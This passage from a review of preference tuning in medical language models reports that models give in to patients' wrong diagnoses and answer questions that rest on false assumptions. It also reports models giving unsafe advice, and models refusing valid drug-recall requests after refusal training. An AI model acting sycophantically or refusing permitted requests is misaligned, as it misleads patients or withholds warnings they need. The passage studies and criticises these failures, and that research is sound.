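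| Classification (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >0.99 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | Llama 3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | 0.003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | 0.004 |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | Llama 3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <0.001 |
| Triage, who replies (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 | <0.001 |
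| Triage, urgency (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >0.99 |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1. Mistral's SFT score on who should reply is 0.52 in the abstract but 0.58 in the results section. DPO beat SFT in seven of the ten comparisons at a significance threshold of 0.01, set to allow for five tests. DPO also took roughly two to four times as much computing time.

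Savage and colleagues conjecture that SFT strengthens simple word associations, which is enough for classification, while DPO also trains on wrong answers and so teaches the model more complex patterns. Their own results fit this poorly. SFT had already brought classification to 0.97 or 0.98, so DPO had almost no room to improve it, whatever kind of thinking the task needs. Mistral gained nothing from DPO on urgency triage, even though that task depends on the sort of abstract criterion that DPO is supposed to teach.

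Triage also fits the idea poorly because each decision has only two possible labels. If "urgent" is right, "not urgent" must be wrong, so the rejected answer adds no information to the chosen one. Llama 3's jump from 0.58 to 0.74 must therefore have another source. It may have come from the second round of training, or from a wider search for good settings, since DPO has the extra parameter $\beta$ to adjust. More SFT would probably not have produced the same gain, because the team had already trained until held-out error levelled off.

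The summaries improved by about a tenth of a point. GPT-4 graded them, and training had pushed the models towards GPT-4's writing and away from Llama 2's, so the summaries may only have become more like GPT-4's. The reasoning task is the best evidence for the conjecture, because a wrong diagnosis gives the model information that the right one doesn't, and because physicians graded the answers.

### The same method on other models

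Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, repeated the main parts of that reasoning test on three other models. They also used medical board questions, asked for written answers and took a random wrong option as the rejected one.

| Model | Untuned | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% |
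| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% |

DPO did better than SFT only on the model with the lowest starting score. Tanna and Jindal argue that training against a random wrong answer helps little when the model can already rule it out, and that a near miss, such as warfarin when the answer is heparin, would help more. Savage and colleagues' two models also started low, at 7% and 22%, and both improved.

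This table supports only tentative conclusions, though, because Tanna and Jindal ran DPO once per model and don't say whether it started from the SFT version. They also used a single learning rate, the highest of the four that Savage and colleagues tried. Their criterion for an "exact match" must also be looser than the one they describe, which requires an answer to reproduce the reference word for word. Such an answer would get full marks for word overlap, so the average overlap for Phi-3-mini after SFT could not be below 0.68, but they report 0.145.

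In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared nine variants of DPO with SFT on a matched set of 10,000 examples, a control missing from the reports on "doctor preference". They used two models that answer questions about medical images. On LLaVA-Med, SFT raised accuracy from 38.7% to 41.0%, while the DPO variants scored between 39.0% and 42.0%. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, SFT raised accuracy from 49.1% to 51.9%, while the DPO variants scored between 49.6% and 53.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of DPO's apparent benefit may come from longer training.

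DPO did better in their expert review. Two experts looked for misread images in 40 captions from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They found severe errors in 82.5% of the untuned model's captions and 85% of the SFT model's, but in only 50% of those from a DPO model trained on rejected answers in which GPT-4o had planted errors. Minor errors became more common, and 40 captions is a small sample. Still, making fewer severe errors, such as mistaking a pathology slide for a photograph, is an improvement that the accuracy scores barely reflected.

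### Four methods on infertility records

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods, using 8,201 real patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. The model was OpenBioLLM, a medical model with 8 billion parameters. For each patient, it had to give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, one of 11 treatment strategies, one of 12 regimens for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that stimulates them.

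SFT taught the model to reproduce the decisions in the records and the reasoning GPT-4o had written for them. The other three methods built on the SFT model. One only added guidelines to the prompt for the model to consult when unsure. DPO and GRPO used a further 1,678 samples from the training records, chosen largely because the SFT model had made mistakes on them. DPO trained on pairs built from the recorded answers and the model's own output. GRPO rewarded the model for matching the recorded type, strategy, regimen and dose.

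| Result on 821 test cases | SFT | Guidelines in prompt | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy (%) | 92.57 | 90.83 | 92.20 | 92.57 |
| Infertility type, macro-F1 | 92.18 | 89.88 | 91.33 | 92.05 |
| Treatment strategy, accuracy (%) | 73.81 | 74.76 | 75.03 | 76.49 |
| Treatment strategy, macro-F1 | 49.18 | 33.31 | 46.62 | 52.99 |
| Stimulation regimen, accuracy (%) | 63.70 | 59.44 | 60.90 | 62.36 |
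| Stimulation regimen, macro-F1 | 7.75 | 5.89 | 8.31 | 6.87 |
| Average accuracy of these three (%) | 76.69 | 75.01 | 76.04 | 77.14 |
| Average macro-F1 of these three | 49.70 | 43.03 | 48.75 | 50.64 |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one correct (%) | 87.45 | 87.21 | 41.29 | 89.40 |
| Initial diagnosis, all correct (%) | 16.08 | 16.09 | 4.63 | 20.32 |
| Starting dose, average error (IU) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

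Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, counting rare ones as much as common ones. For regimens, it stays below 9 out of 100 with every method, so none of the models could recognise more than a few of the 12 regimens.

GRPO has the best averages, but its lead in accuracy over plain SFT is less than half a point. SFT matches GRPO on infertility type and beats it on regimen and dose. GRPO's 2.7-point gain on strategy had a p-value of 0.02, which rose to 0.12 after correction for multiple comparisons.

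DPO looks harmless on the averages, which leave out the initial diagnosis. There, the share of cases with at least one correct diagnosis fell by more than half. This was after a single epoch, meaning one pass through the training pairs. To check that they hadn't simply stopped too soon, Liu and colleagues trained for longer:

| DPO training | Infertility type | Treatment strategy | Stimulation regimen | Dose error (IU) |
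|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 92.2% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 45.1 |
| 2 epochs | 72% | 12% | 38% | 55.5 |
| Up to 10 epochs, with early stopping | 53.6% | 9.4% | 18% | 58.5 |

Before DPO, the model matched the recorded treatment strategy in about three-quarters of the test cases. After two epochs, its accuracy was far below the 59% it would have achieved by recommending standard in vitro fertilization (IVF) to everyone.

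### How DPO collapses

Liu and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of DPO, in which the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it likelihood collapse. As the Olmo example showed, the loss permits this as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls more.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows how it can happen in a toy model that treats an answer as a bag of separate words. Suppose such a model knows only four words, writes three-word answers and starts with every answer equally likely. The chosen answer is "leave four hours" and the rejected one is "leave three hours". Since the answers differ in one word, DPO can widen the gap only by making "four" more likely and "three" less likely in every position:

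| Answer | At the start | After some training | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "leave four hours" (chosen) | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| "leave three hours" (rejected) | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| "four four four" (in neither) | 1.6% | 15% | 47% |

The loss falls at every step, and the model ends up writing "four four four". Real language models take word order into account and fail less crudely, but their probabilities can change in a similar way. In *3D-Properties* (2024), the chosen answers first became more likely and then less likely, and the lost probability went to answers outside the pairs. Once the decline begins, it tends to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it over the next three.

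This explains why early stopping did not protect the infertility model. Liu and colleagues used the loss on held-out pairs to decide when to stop training, and that loss can keep falling while the answers get worse. Savage and colleagues chose their final models by performance on a separate set of cases, which is a better safeguard.

The choice of training cases may have worsened the results in Chengdu. The SFT model recommended standard IVF too often, and the extra samples concentrated on its mistakes, so standard IVF probably appeared in many of the rejected answers. The samples also included 300 cases in which the model got everything right. If those cases also went into the pairs, DPO made correct decisions less likely.

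One common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which also rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a high probability. Kim and colleagues tried this with the planted-error pairs, and accuracy rose slightly on LLaVA-Med (41.3% to 42.0%) but fell on HuatuoGPT-Vision (53.2% to 51.7%). Another option is a method that learns from answers the model generates during training. Using the same reward signal for each method, *ProMedical* (2026) reports 72.1% accuracy for DPO on fixed pairs, 74.2% for PPO and 76.4% for GRPO. However, GRPO can also collapse, as it did on Qwen2.5 under every setting Tanna and Jindal tried.

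Building medical pairs whose answers differ only in the decisive detail, such as the left lung or the right, prevents the model from learning style instead of medicine. But *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies this similarity as an important cause of collapse, and in the toy model the chosen answer loses probability faster when the two answers are more alike.

Preference pairs that differ in only one detail have worked well so far. Kim and colleagues made such pairs by having GPT-4o change one detail of a correct answer. DPO on 10,000 of them brought LLaVA-Med to 45.5%, against 41.0% for SFT, though they did not run SFT on the same chosen answers. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* applies the reward only to the words that differ. Its method beat ordinary DPO by about five points on average on each of two models. The method also needs a strong penalty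 for drifting from the starting model. Without it, a quality score for X-ray reports dropped by 22 points.

### The "alignment paradox"

The best-known result from the infertility study concerns GRPO, not DPO. Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors, reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. For each case they saw the SFT model's answer, the GRPO model's answer and the plan from the patient's record, with reasoning drafted by GPT-4o and checked by specialists. They chose the SFT answer as best in 51.2% of judgements, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the recorded plan in 22.6%.

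Liu and colleagues describe an "alignment paradox", in which tuning that raises a model's automatic scores may lower the quality of its reasoning and planning as judged by doctors. This is plausible, because GRPO's reward was based on four recorded decisions and did not directly encourage sound reasoning. But the result is not evidence about tuning on doctors' choices, since that reward did not use anyone's preferences and the specialists did not review the DPO model.

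The result also rests heavily on one reviewer, who preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time. The other preferred SFT 54% of the time, which is close to chance. On five-point scales for diagnosis, reasoning and feasibility, SFT led by at most 0.12 points, and none of the differences was significant after correction. The reviewers gave identical scores 41% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.05. Kappa was low partly because 86% of all scores were fours or fives, the bunching problem described earlier, but Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by bunching, was still only 0.32.

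The specialists' ratings were almost the same whether or not an answer agreed with the patient's record. SFT answers with exactly the recorded dose averaged 4.23 for feasibility, and other SFT answers averaged 4.19. Several doses may have been reasonable, or the specialists may have been responding to how well the plan was written. They also marked invented or irrelevant content slightly less often in GRPO's answers (15%) than in SFT's (18.5%), which does not fit the paradox.

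As further support, Liu and colleagues cite a group of treatments on which GRPO did worse than SFT. But this decline appears in the automatic scores, so it can't show that automatic scores and doctors disagree.

### Knowledge the model already has

*MedLLM* tests DPO on a 0.1-billion-parameter model with very little knowledge. Its developers paired each correct examination answer with every wrong option. DPO multiplied the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers by 5.2, but from a small base, 0.10 to 0.54. A right answer was typically 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one before DPO and 1.7 times as likely after it. Average accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%, and much of the wider gap can come from questions the model already answered correctly. On board examination questions with four options, the model reached 28.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

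The developers conclude that DPO sharpens distinctions a model can already make but doesn't supply missing facts. Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, examined the same idea for reinforcement learning on medical images. They compared a model's accuracy on one try with its chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. A large difference means the model can find the answer but doesn't do so reliably.

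The study compared GRPO training on the same base model with and without medical SFT. GRPO mainly raised first-try accuracy, and the 16-try score limited how far it could rise. SFT raised both. When GRPO-trained models were tested on unfamiliar kinds of image, first-try accuracy hardly changed and the 16-try score sometimes fell, which meant the model could no longer find some answers it had found before. The study therefore advises developers to measure the 16-try score first and to use SFT if it is low.

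An ability can also survive training that seems to have removed it. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), Llama scored between 0.17 and 0.28 out of 1 for its reasoning about radiology reports before tuning. SFT reduced the score to zero on all three data sets, and GRPO then raised it to between 0.57 and 0.80. Reinforcement learning can therefore restore reasoning that SFT has suppressed, although the Chengdu infertility study might suggest that it always erodes reasoning. In that study, SFT had taught the model to reason, and GRPO could only preserve that ability or damage it.

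Sharpening is particularly risky for patients with uncommon needs, because a model can raise its average score by favouring the common answer. In the infertility study, GRPO matched the recorded strategy in 22 more test cases than SFT did. It gained 25 among patients whose recorded strategy was standard IVF, but lost 9 of 61 correct answers among those who needed a single sperm injected into the egg. Liu and colleagues suspect the loss occurred because sperm test results appeared only in free-text notes. For embryo testing for single-gene disorders, which was also rare, GRPO got 10 of 16 cases right, compared with 7 for SFT.

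Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, found a similar trade-off in simulated consultations, where a model receives a small penalty for each question it asks before committing to an action. After SFT had taught the model to ask carefully, GRPO raised the average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but it did worse on high-risk cases. Rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty helped in the diagnostic task, although that test set had only two high-risk cases. When biased SFT data left a gap in how the model handled rare emergencies, GRPO did not reliably correct it, even when the model could still occasionally produce the right action by chance.

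## Tests of empathy, agreement with the patient and safety

People who write to a chatbot about their health are often worried, and some have already settled on the wrong diagnosis. Tests based on examination questions and hospital records leave this out. Developers train models to answer such people kindly, and several teams have tested whether this makes the answers less correct or less safe. Most used example answers or constructed pairs, so their results are better evidence about the kind of answer a developer aims for than about the people who label answers.

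### Warmer answers, more errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and counted the extra mistakes. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) and GPT-4o. The team started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 answers in a warmer style, under instructions to keep the meaning and the facts, and the team checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then used SFT to train the five models to imitate the rewrites.

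Before and after this training, each model answered 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The team reworded the questions from exam style ("A 15-year-old boy presents with") to how a relative might ask them ("My brother, a 15-year-old"), and asked for free-text answers. The models also answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common misconceptions and 125 prompts that invited conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a sample of its grades.

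The warm models made 8.6 percentage points more errors on MedQA, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. A regression that adjusts for model and task puts the average at 7.43 points. The original models had been wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, so the relative increase averaged about 60%. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the four task averages.)

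The team then added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed a feeling, deferred to the model or stated a wrong answer as a belief:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

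Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so the effect of emotion came mainly from sadness. The original models also made more errors when the user stated a wrong belief, and the figures in the table are in addition to those errors. A warm model is therefore close to its least reliable when a patient writes that she feels miserable and mistakenly thinks three hours is long enough between doses of paracetamol.

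### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations for the warm models' errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the smallest, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. All five still refused harmful requests at about the same rate. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. After adjustment for length, however, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher.

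The most informative control was "cold" training, in which the team had the same answers rewritten in a direct, unemotional style and trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. GPT-4o's cold version was trained at a lower learning rate than its warm version, which might have kept its error rate down, but the other two models used identical settings for both versions. For these larger models, the training data and procedure alone can't explain the warm versions' errors.

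Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They rebuilt the data set with more conversations (15,870) and added a control that the original experiment lacked, a model trained on the ChatGPT answers with no change of tone. This model's medical scores were almost the same as the warm model's.

| Model | MedQA: original | MedQA: neutral training | MedQA: warm training | Medical reasoning: original | Medical reasoning: neutral training | Medical reasoning: warm training |
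|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 59% | 57% | 56% | 43% | 42% | 41% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 66% | 63% | 62% | 49% | 37% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion) | 68% | 58% | 59% | 47% | 37% | 37% |

Where scores fell, they fell nearly as much with neutral training. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to a mismatch between the casual conversations used for training and the single factual questions used in the tests.

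The two results are compatible. The reply used only small models, and the original experiment had no cold control for its two smallest models, one of which had visibly lost general knowledge. Some of the 8.6-point rise on MedQA may therefore reflect ordinary damage from fine-tuning. But the reply does little to explain the larger gaps with mistaken users. Its sycophancy test was so hard that Llama resisted the user's view only 3.7% of the time even before warm training, so that rate could hardly fall further.

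The reply also contains evidence for the other side. Simply instructing Llama 8B to be warm, in the words of the original experiment's prompt, lowered its MedQA score from 55% to 43% and its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. This involved no training, so a mismatch in the training data can't explain the drops. GPT-4o-mini lost only about two points on MedQA under the same instruction. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts raised Llama's MedQA score to 62%, so indiscriminate warmth seems to be the problem.

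Better examples may avoid much of the damage. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, about a fifth of them medical examination and reasoning questions, and had GPT-4o answer them all warmly. After training on these, the three models' MedQA scores changed by at most two points. The gain in empathy was also smaller. On a test with mental health questions, warm training on the casual conversations had raised two of the models' scores by more than 0.8 points, while the new set raised those two by at most 0.14 and lowered the third. The team's own empathy scorers gave the new set better results, ranking the warm version first in 17 of 18 comparisons.

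A patient's distress can also lower accuracy in a model that hasn't been trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama's score dropped from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

### From warm examples to preference labels

The warmth experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without preference labels. It therefore shows the risk of training a model to answer warmly whatever the question, not a fault in preference labels themselves. Training on preference labels would carry the same risk if the judges rewarded warmth more than correctness, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest human raters may do.

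According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), preference-based training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user are more common among its high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken patient in 20% of its answers, but in 40% of the answers that a reward model scores highly. Training that favours high scores will then push agreement above 20%. If only 10% of the high-scoring answers agreed with the patient, the same training would reduce agreement. The outcome depends on what the judges rewarded, so they work against sycophancy when they prefer a kind correction to a kind but wrong answer.

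Shi and colleagues tested a reward for empathy on a small scale. They trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) with GRPO on 3,000 everyday emotional messages, and another language model scored each answer mainly for empathy, with smaller rewards for length and quality. Empathy on the mental health test rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Medical performance hardly changed, with MedQA accuracy going from 61% to 63% and medical reasoning from 36% to 35%. But trivia accuracy fell from 35% to 29%, and a measure of honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. This was a single run and the reward came from a model, so it is weak evidence about labels from people. But it suggests that a medical exam can miss a loss of reliability that other tests detect.

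### Soothing answers as the chosen ones

Two studies report that DPO made medical models more empathetic without loss of knowledge. Both used constructed pairs, and neither measured medical error.

The intended users in *Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025) were people caring for relatives with dementia. A language model wrote a chosen answer and a rejected answer to each of 1,000 questions. For the rejected answer, the sample prompt asked for complex terminology, a rude and cold tone, a prescription for supplements or medication, and 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For the chosen answer, it asked for simple words, a friendly tone, no prescriptions and 100 tokens. Both answers were supposed to use accurate terminology.

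A model can learn to prefer the chosen answers by being brief and polite and avoiding mention of drugs, without learning which medical claims are true. Avoiding prescriptions is a sensible precaution for a chatbot, but it also limits what the chatbot can usefully tell people. A patient who asks about taking two more paracetamol tablets needs to know how long to wait between doses, and a friendly answer that leaves this out doesn't help her.

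Umucu and colleagues tested three models on 500 further questions. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning to reference answers, which a language model had written from peer-reviewed sources, and used other models to judge whether the two agreed on the facts. All three models improved. Llama, for example, rose from 0.730 to 0.782 on one of the factual scores. But no clinician graded the answers, and a model trained on short, plain answers may match short, plain references better because of style. The size of the empathy gain is also unclear, since Llama's score rises from 0.71 to 0.83 in the text but from 0.696 to 0.725 in the table.

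Similarity scores are a particularly poor test of medical safety. "Leave three hours between doses" and "leave four hours between doses" score as nearly the same in meaning. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) use a similarity score in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* but warn that it doesn't capture errors such as wrong dosages.

The other study, *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, trained its model to prefer soothing rewrites of doctors' answers over the originals. GPT-4o-mini produced the rewrites from about 50,000 exchanges on a consultation website. It also reworded each patient's question to express a negative emotion, such as fear or distrust.

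Suppose the doctor wrote "leave four hours" and the rewrite adds two kind sentences around the same advice. DPO makes the rewrite more likely relative to the doctor's answer. Both contain the advice, so its effect on the loss largely cancels, and the model learns mostly about tone. If the rewrite omits the four hours, training reinforces the omission. Over thousands of pairs, the model also learns to avoid the doctors' brief, direct style, whatever the content.

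The study also trained a model by SFT on the chosen answers alone. An emotion-scoring model gave the DPO version an average of 0.67 for empathy, comfort and reassurance, compared with 0.64 for both the SFT version and the untuned model with a prompt. The DPO version shared fewer words with the doctors' answers, scoring 23.8 against the SFT version's 27.3, and fewer with the soothing rewrites too. The study calls these word-overlap scores a measure of knowledge. Long or unusual phrasing also lowers them, so they don't establish that the DPO version had less knowledge, but they don't show that its advice was right either.

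The printed examples are more worrying. One patient fears that he caught HIV when a condom broke, although he has tested negative several times over three months. The DPO model's answer praises him for seeking help and offers to prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce his risk. Such drugs can prevent infection only if the patient starts them within about 72 hours of exposure. The SFT model's answer is no better, since it assures him that "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV". In another example, a patient with burning feet asks whether a test can show nerve damage. The SFT model's answer suggests neuropathy, a neurologist and an MRI scan, while the DPO model's answer offers sympathy and an appointment but names no condition or test. According to the study, DPO's emphasis on comfort sometimes reduces the information in an answer. The model had only a billion parameters. A larger one would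 probably have had more medical knowledge, but the same preference pairs would have trained it toward the same emphasis on comfort.

Comforting a patient can be the wrong treatment even when all the facts given are correct. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A sycophantic model may list unlikely routes of infection and offer reassurance, which accommodates the fear. A skilled clinician would try to show the patient that the feared outcome doesn't happen.

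One way to limit these risks is to leave the medical content to a doctor and use the model only to adjust the tone. Barone and colleagues had models rewrite doctors' answers without training them for the task. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning and were easier to read, and patients preferred them for clarity and tone. When the models wrote their own answers, a prompt that asked for empathy made the language simpler but did not bring the content significantly closer to that of the doctors' answers.

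### Patients with mistaken beliefs

Kindness is most likely to conflict with correctness when the patient is wrong. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily nine models give in to pressure from a patient. A simulated patient described a case, received a list of possible diagnoses, and then insisted on a different one over three turns. The patient added no new symptoms, so the model had no medical reason to change its answer.

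On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% of those where the diagnosis was a plausible alternative. The two newest commercial models did so less often in these conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When patients claimed to have a disease that the experimenters had made up, Claude never accepted it and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, but Google's open model Gemma 3 accepted it in half.

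A patient who expressed doubt without proposing a diagnosis led the models to change theirs more often than most of the patients who proposed one, so the models seem to react to disagreement itself. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations in which the patient suggested a plausible alternative, usually to something the patient hadn't suggested. Some of those changes may have been improvements, because the cases were difficult and the first diagnosis was often wrong. Adopting the patient's incorrect diagnosis is therefore a clearer sign of sycophancy than changing the diagnosis.

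Real patients often ask questions that rest on a mistaken assumption. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 posts from r/AskDocs in which a verified clinician corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. GPT-5 found the posts by comparing the patient's question with the one the clinician in effect answered. Physicians' spot checks found that it missed 1 case in 60 and wrongly included 7 in 300.

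One example, altered for privacy, is a 67-year-old woman on insulin who has a red, painful toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs someone to examine the toe promptly, because infections in diabetic feet can become serious. A good answer would say so and give no instructions for removing the splinter. The team tested five models on 100 such questions and scored these two requirements separately:

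| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Answered as if the assumption were true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 50% | 74% |
| MedGemma (27 billion) | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 72% | 80% |

The percentages for GPT-5 add up to 161, so in at least 61 of the 100 answers it must have warned the patient and then helped her do what it had warned against. Physicians read ten answers in which GPT-5 had made the correction and found that three devoted no more than 5% of their length to it.

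Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. Even when the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false, Claude Opus 4.5 still answered as if they were true in 33% of cases and GPT-5 in 60%. Sambara and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to equate helpfulness with answering the question asked, and that the reward often depends on the person who asked it. Preference labels could plausibly lead to unsafe advice this way, since a patient who wants the splinter out may well prefer the answer with instructions. However, the experiment did not test whether this happens, and it used only questions that needed correction, so a model that corrected every patient would have scored perfectly.

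### A remedy that refuses too much

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, and the models had matched the names almost perfectly in earlier tests. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote it for 47, and the 70-billion version refused fewer than half of the requests.

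Prompting helped the stronger models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason when the prompt allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the drugs' names first. The team then used SFT to train GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama on 300 good responses from larger models. On cancer drugs not included in the training, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100% and Llama's from 30% to 99%. The refusals also carried over to questions about writers, singers and places with two names. Scores on ten general and medical tests hardly changed.

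In a smaller test, the team gave the tuned models 20 reasonable requests, half of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a medical assistant, since a patient who asks about a real recall needs the warning. Every training example rejected an illogical request, so the training did little to teach the models when to comply. Adding pairs for valid requests, with the helpful answer chosen and the refusal rejected, could in principle teach them both to refuse illogical requests and to comply with valid ones.

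Fine-tuning may be able to make models safer without making them less warm. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that general warmth training weakened safety, while another form of fine-tuning improved safety and also made every model warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that their warm models refused harmful requests as reliably as the originals, so the effect of warmth training on safety probably depends on the training examples.

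Medical training may help as well. In the tests with insistent patients, Gemma 3 changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of the conversations about a plausible alternative, while MedGemma, the medical model built on the same base, did so in 48.3%. Manoranjan and colleagues attribute this difference to medical fine-tuning. The difference could come from better knowledge, different example answers or a change in the reward, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

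### Audits of public chatbots

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest check on the advice patients actually receive, in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. They put 222 questions to four public chatbots, nearly all of them between September and December 2024. The questions were short requests for advice like those people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Licensed physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below the standard of a board-certified physician, and as unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient.

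| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama (mostly 3.1) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

(Gemini's unsafe rate is derived from the published significance tests.) Claude gave unsafe answers significantly less often than GPT-4o and Llama did. The dangerous advice included giving water to young infants, which can kill them, and feeding a baby milk from a breast infected with herpes. The most common fault was not asking the patient for necessary information. Asked about sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o accepted the patient's own diagnosis and didn't mention that back pain can be a sign of premature labour.

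Only one physician graded the answers to each question, so the rates depend partly on how strict that physician was. The comparison between chatbots is fairer because the same physician graded all four answers. The audit also didn't compare the chatbots' answers with doctors' answers, and all four chatbots are now old. The tests with insistent patients and mistaken assumptions cover newer models, but they deliberately focus on difficult situations, so their failure rates can't show whether ordinary medical advice has become safer since 2024.

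None of these audits can isolate the effect of preference tuning. Claude and GPT-4o differ in their original training text, size, example answers, preference labels and the hidden instructions that their makers add to each conversation. Any of these could explain why one gave less unsafe advice than the other. Comparing old and new versions of the same chatbot has the same weakness, since its maker usually changes several of these things at once. For instance, chatbots might fail to ask questions because judges prefer answers that look complete, or equally because the example answers never ask anything. Finding out would require a developer to supply two copies of one model that differed only in the preference labels used to tune them, and physicians to grade both copies' answers to questions from worried and mistaken patients.

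## What clinicians' choices between answers track

A preference label doesn't show why a clinician chose an answer, but researchers can learn more by asking about each quality of the answer separately. Google's researchers did this in 2023, and a much larger study in 2026 compared clinicians' choices with the safety scores they gave.

### Physicians' ratings of Med-PaLM 2

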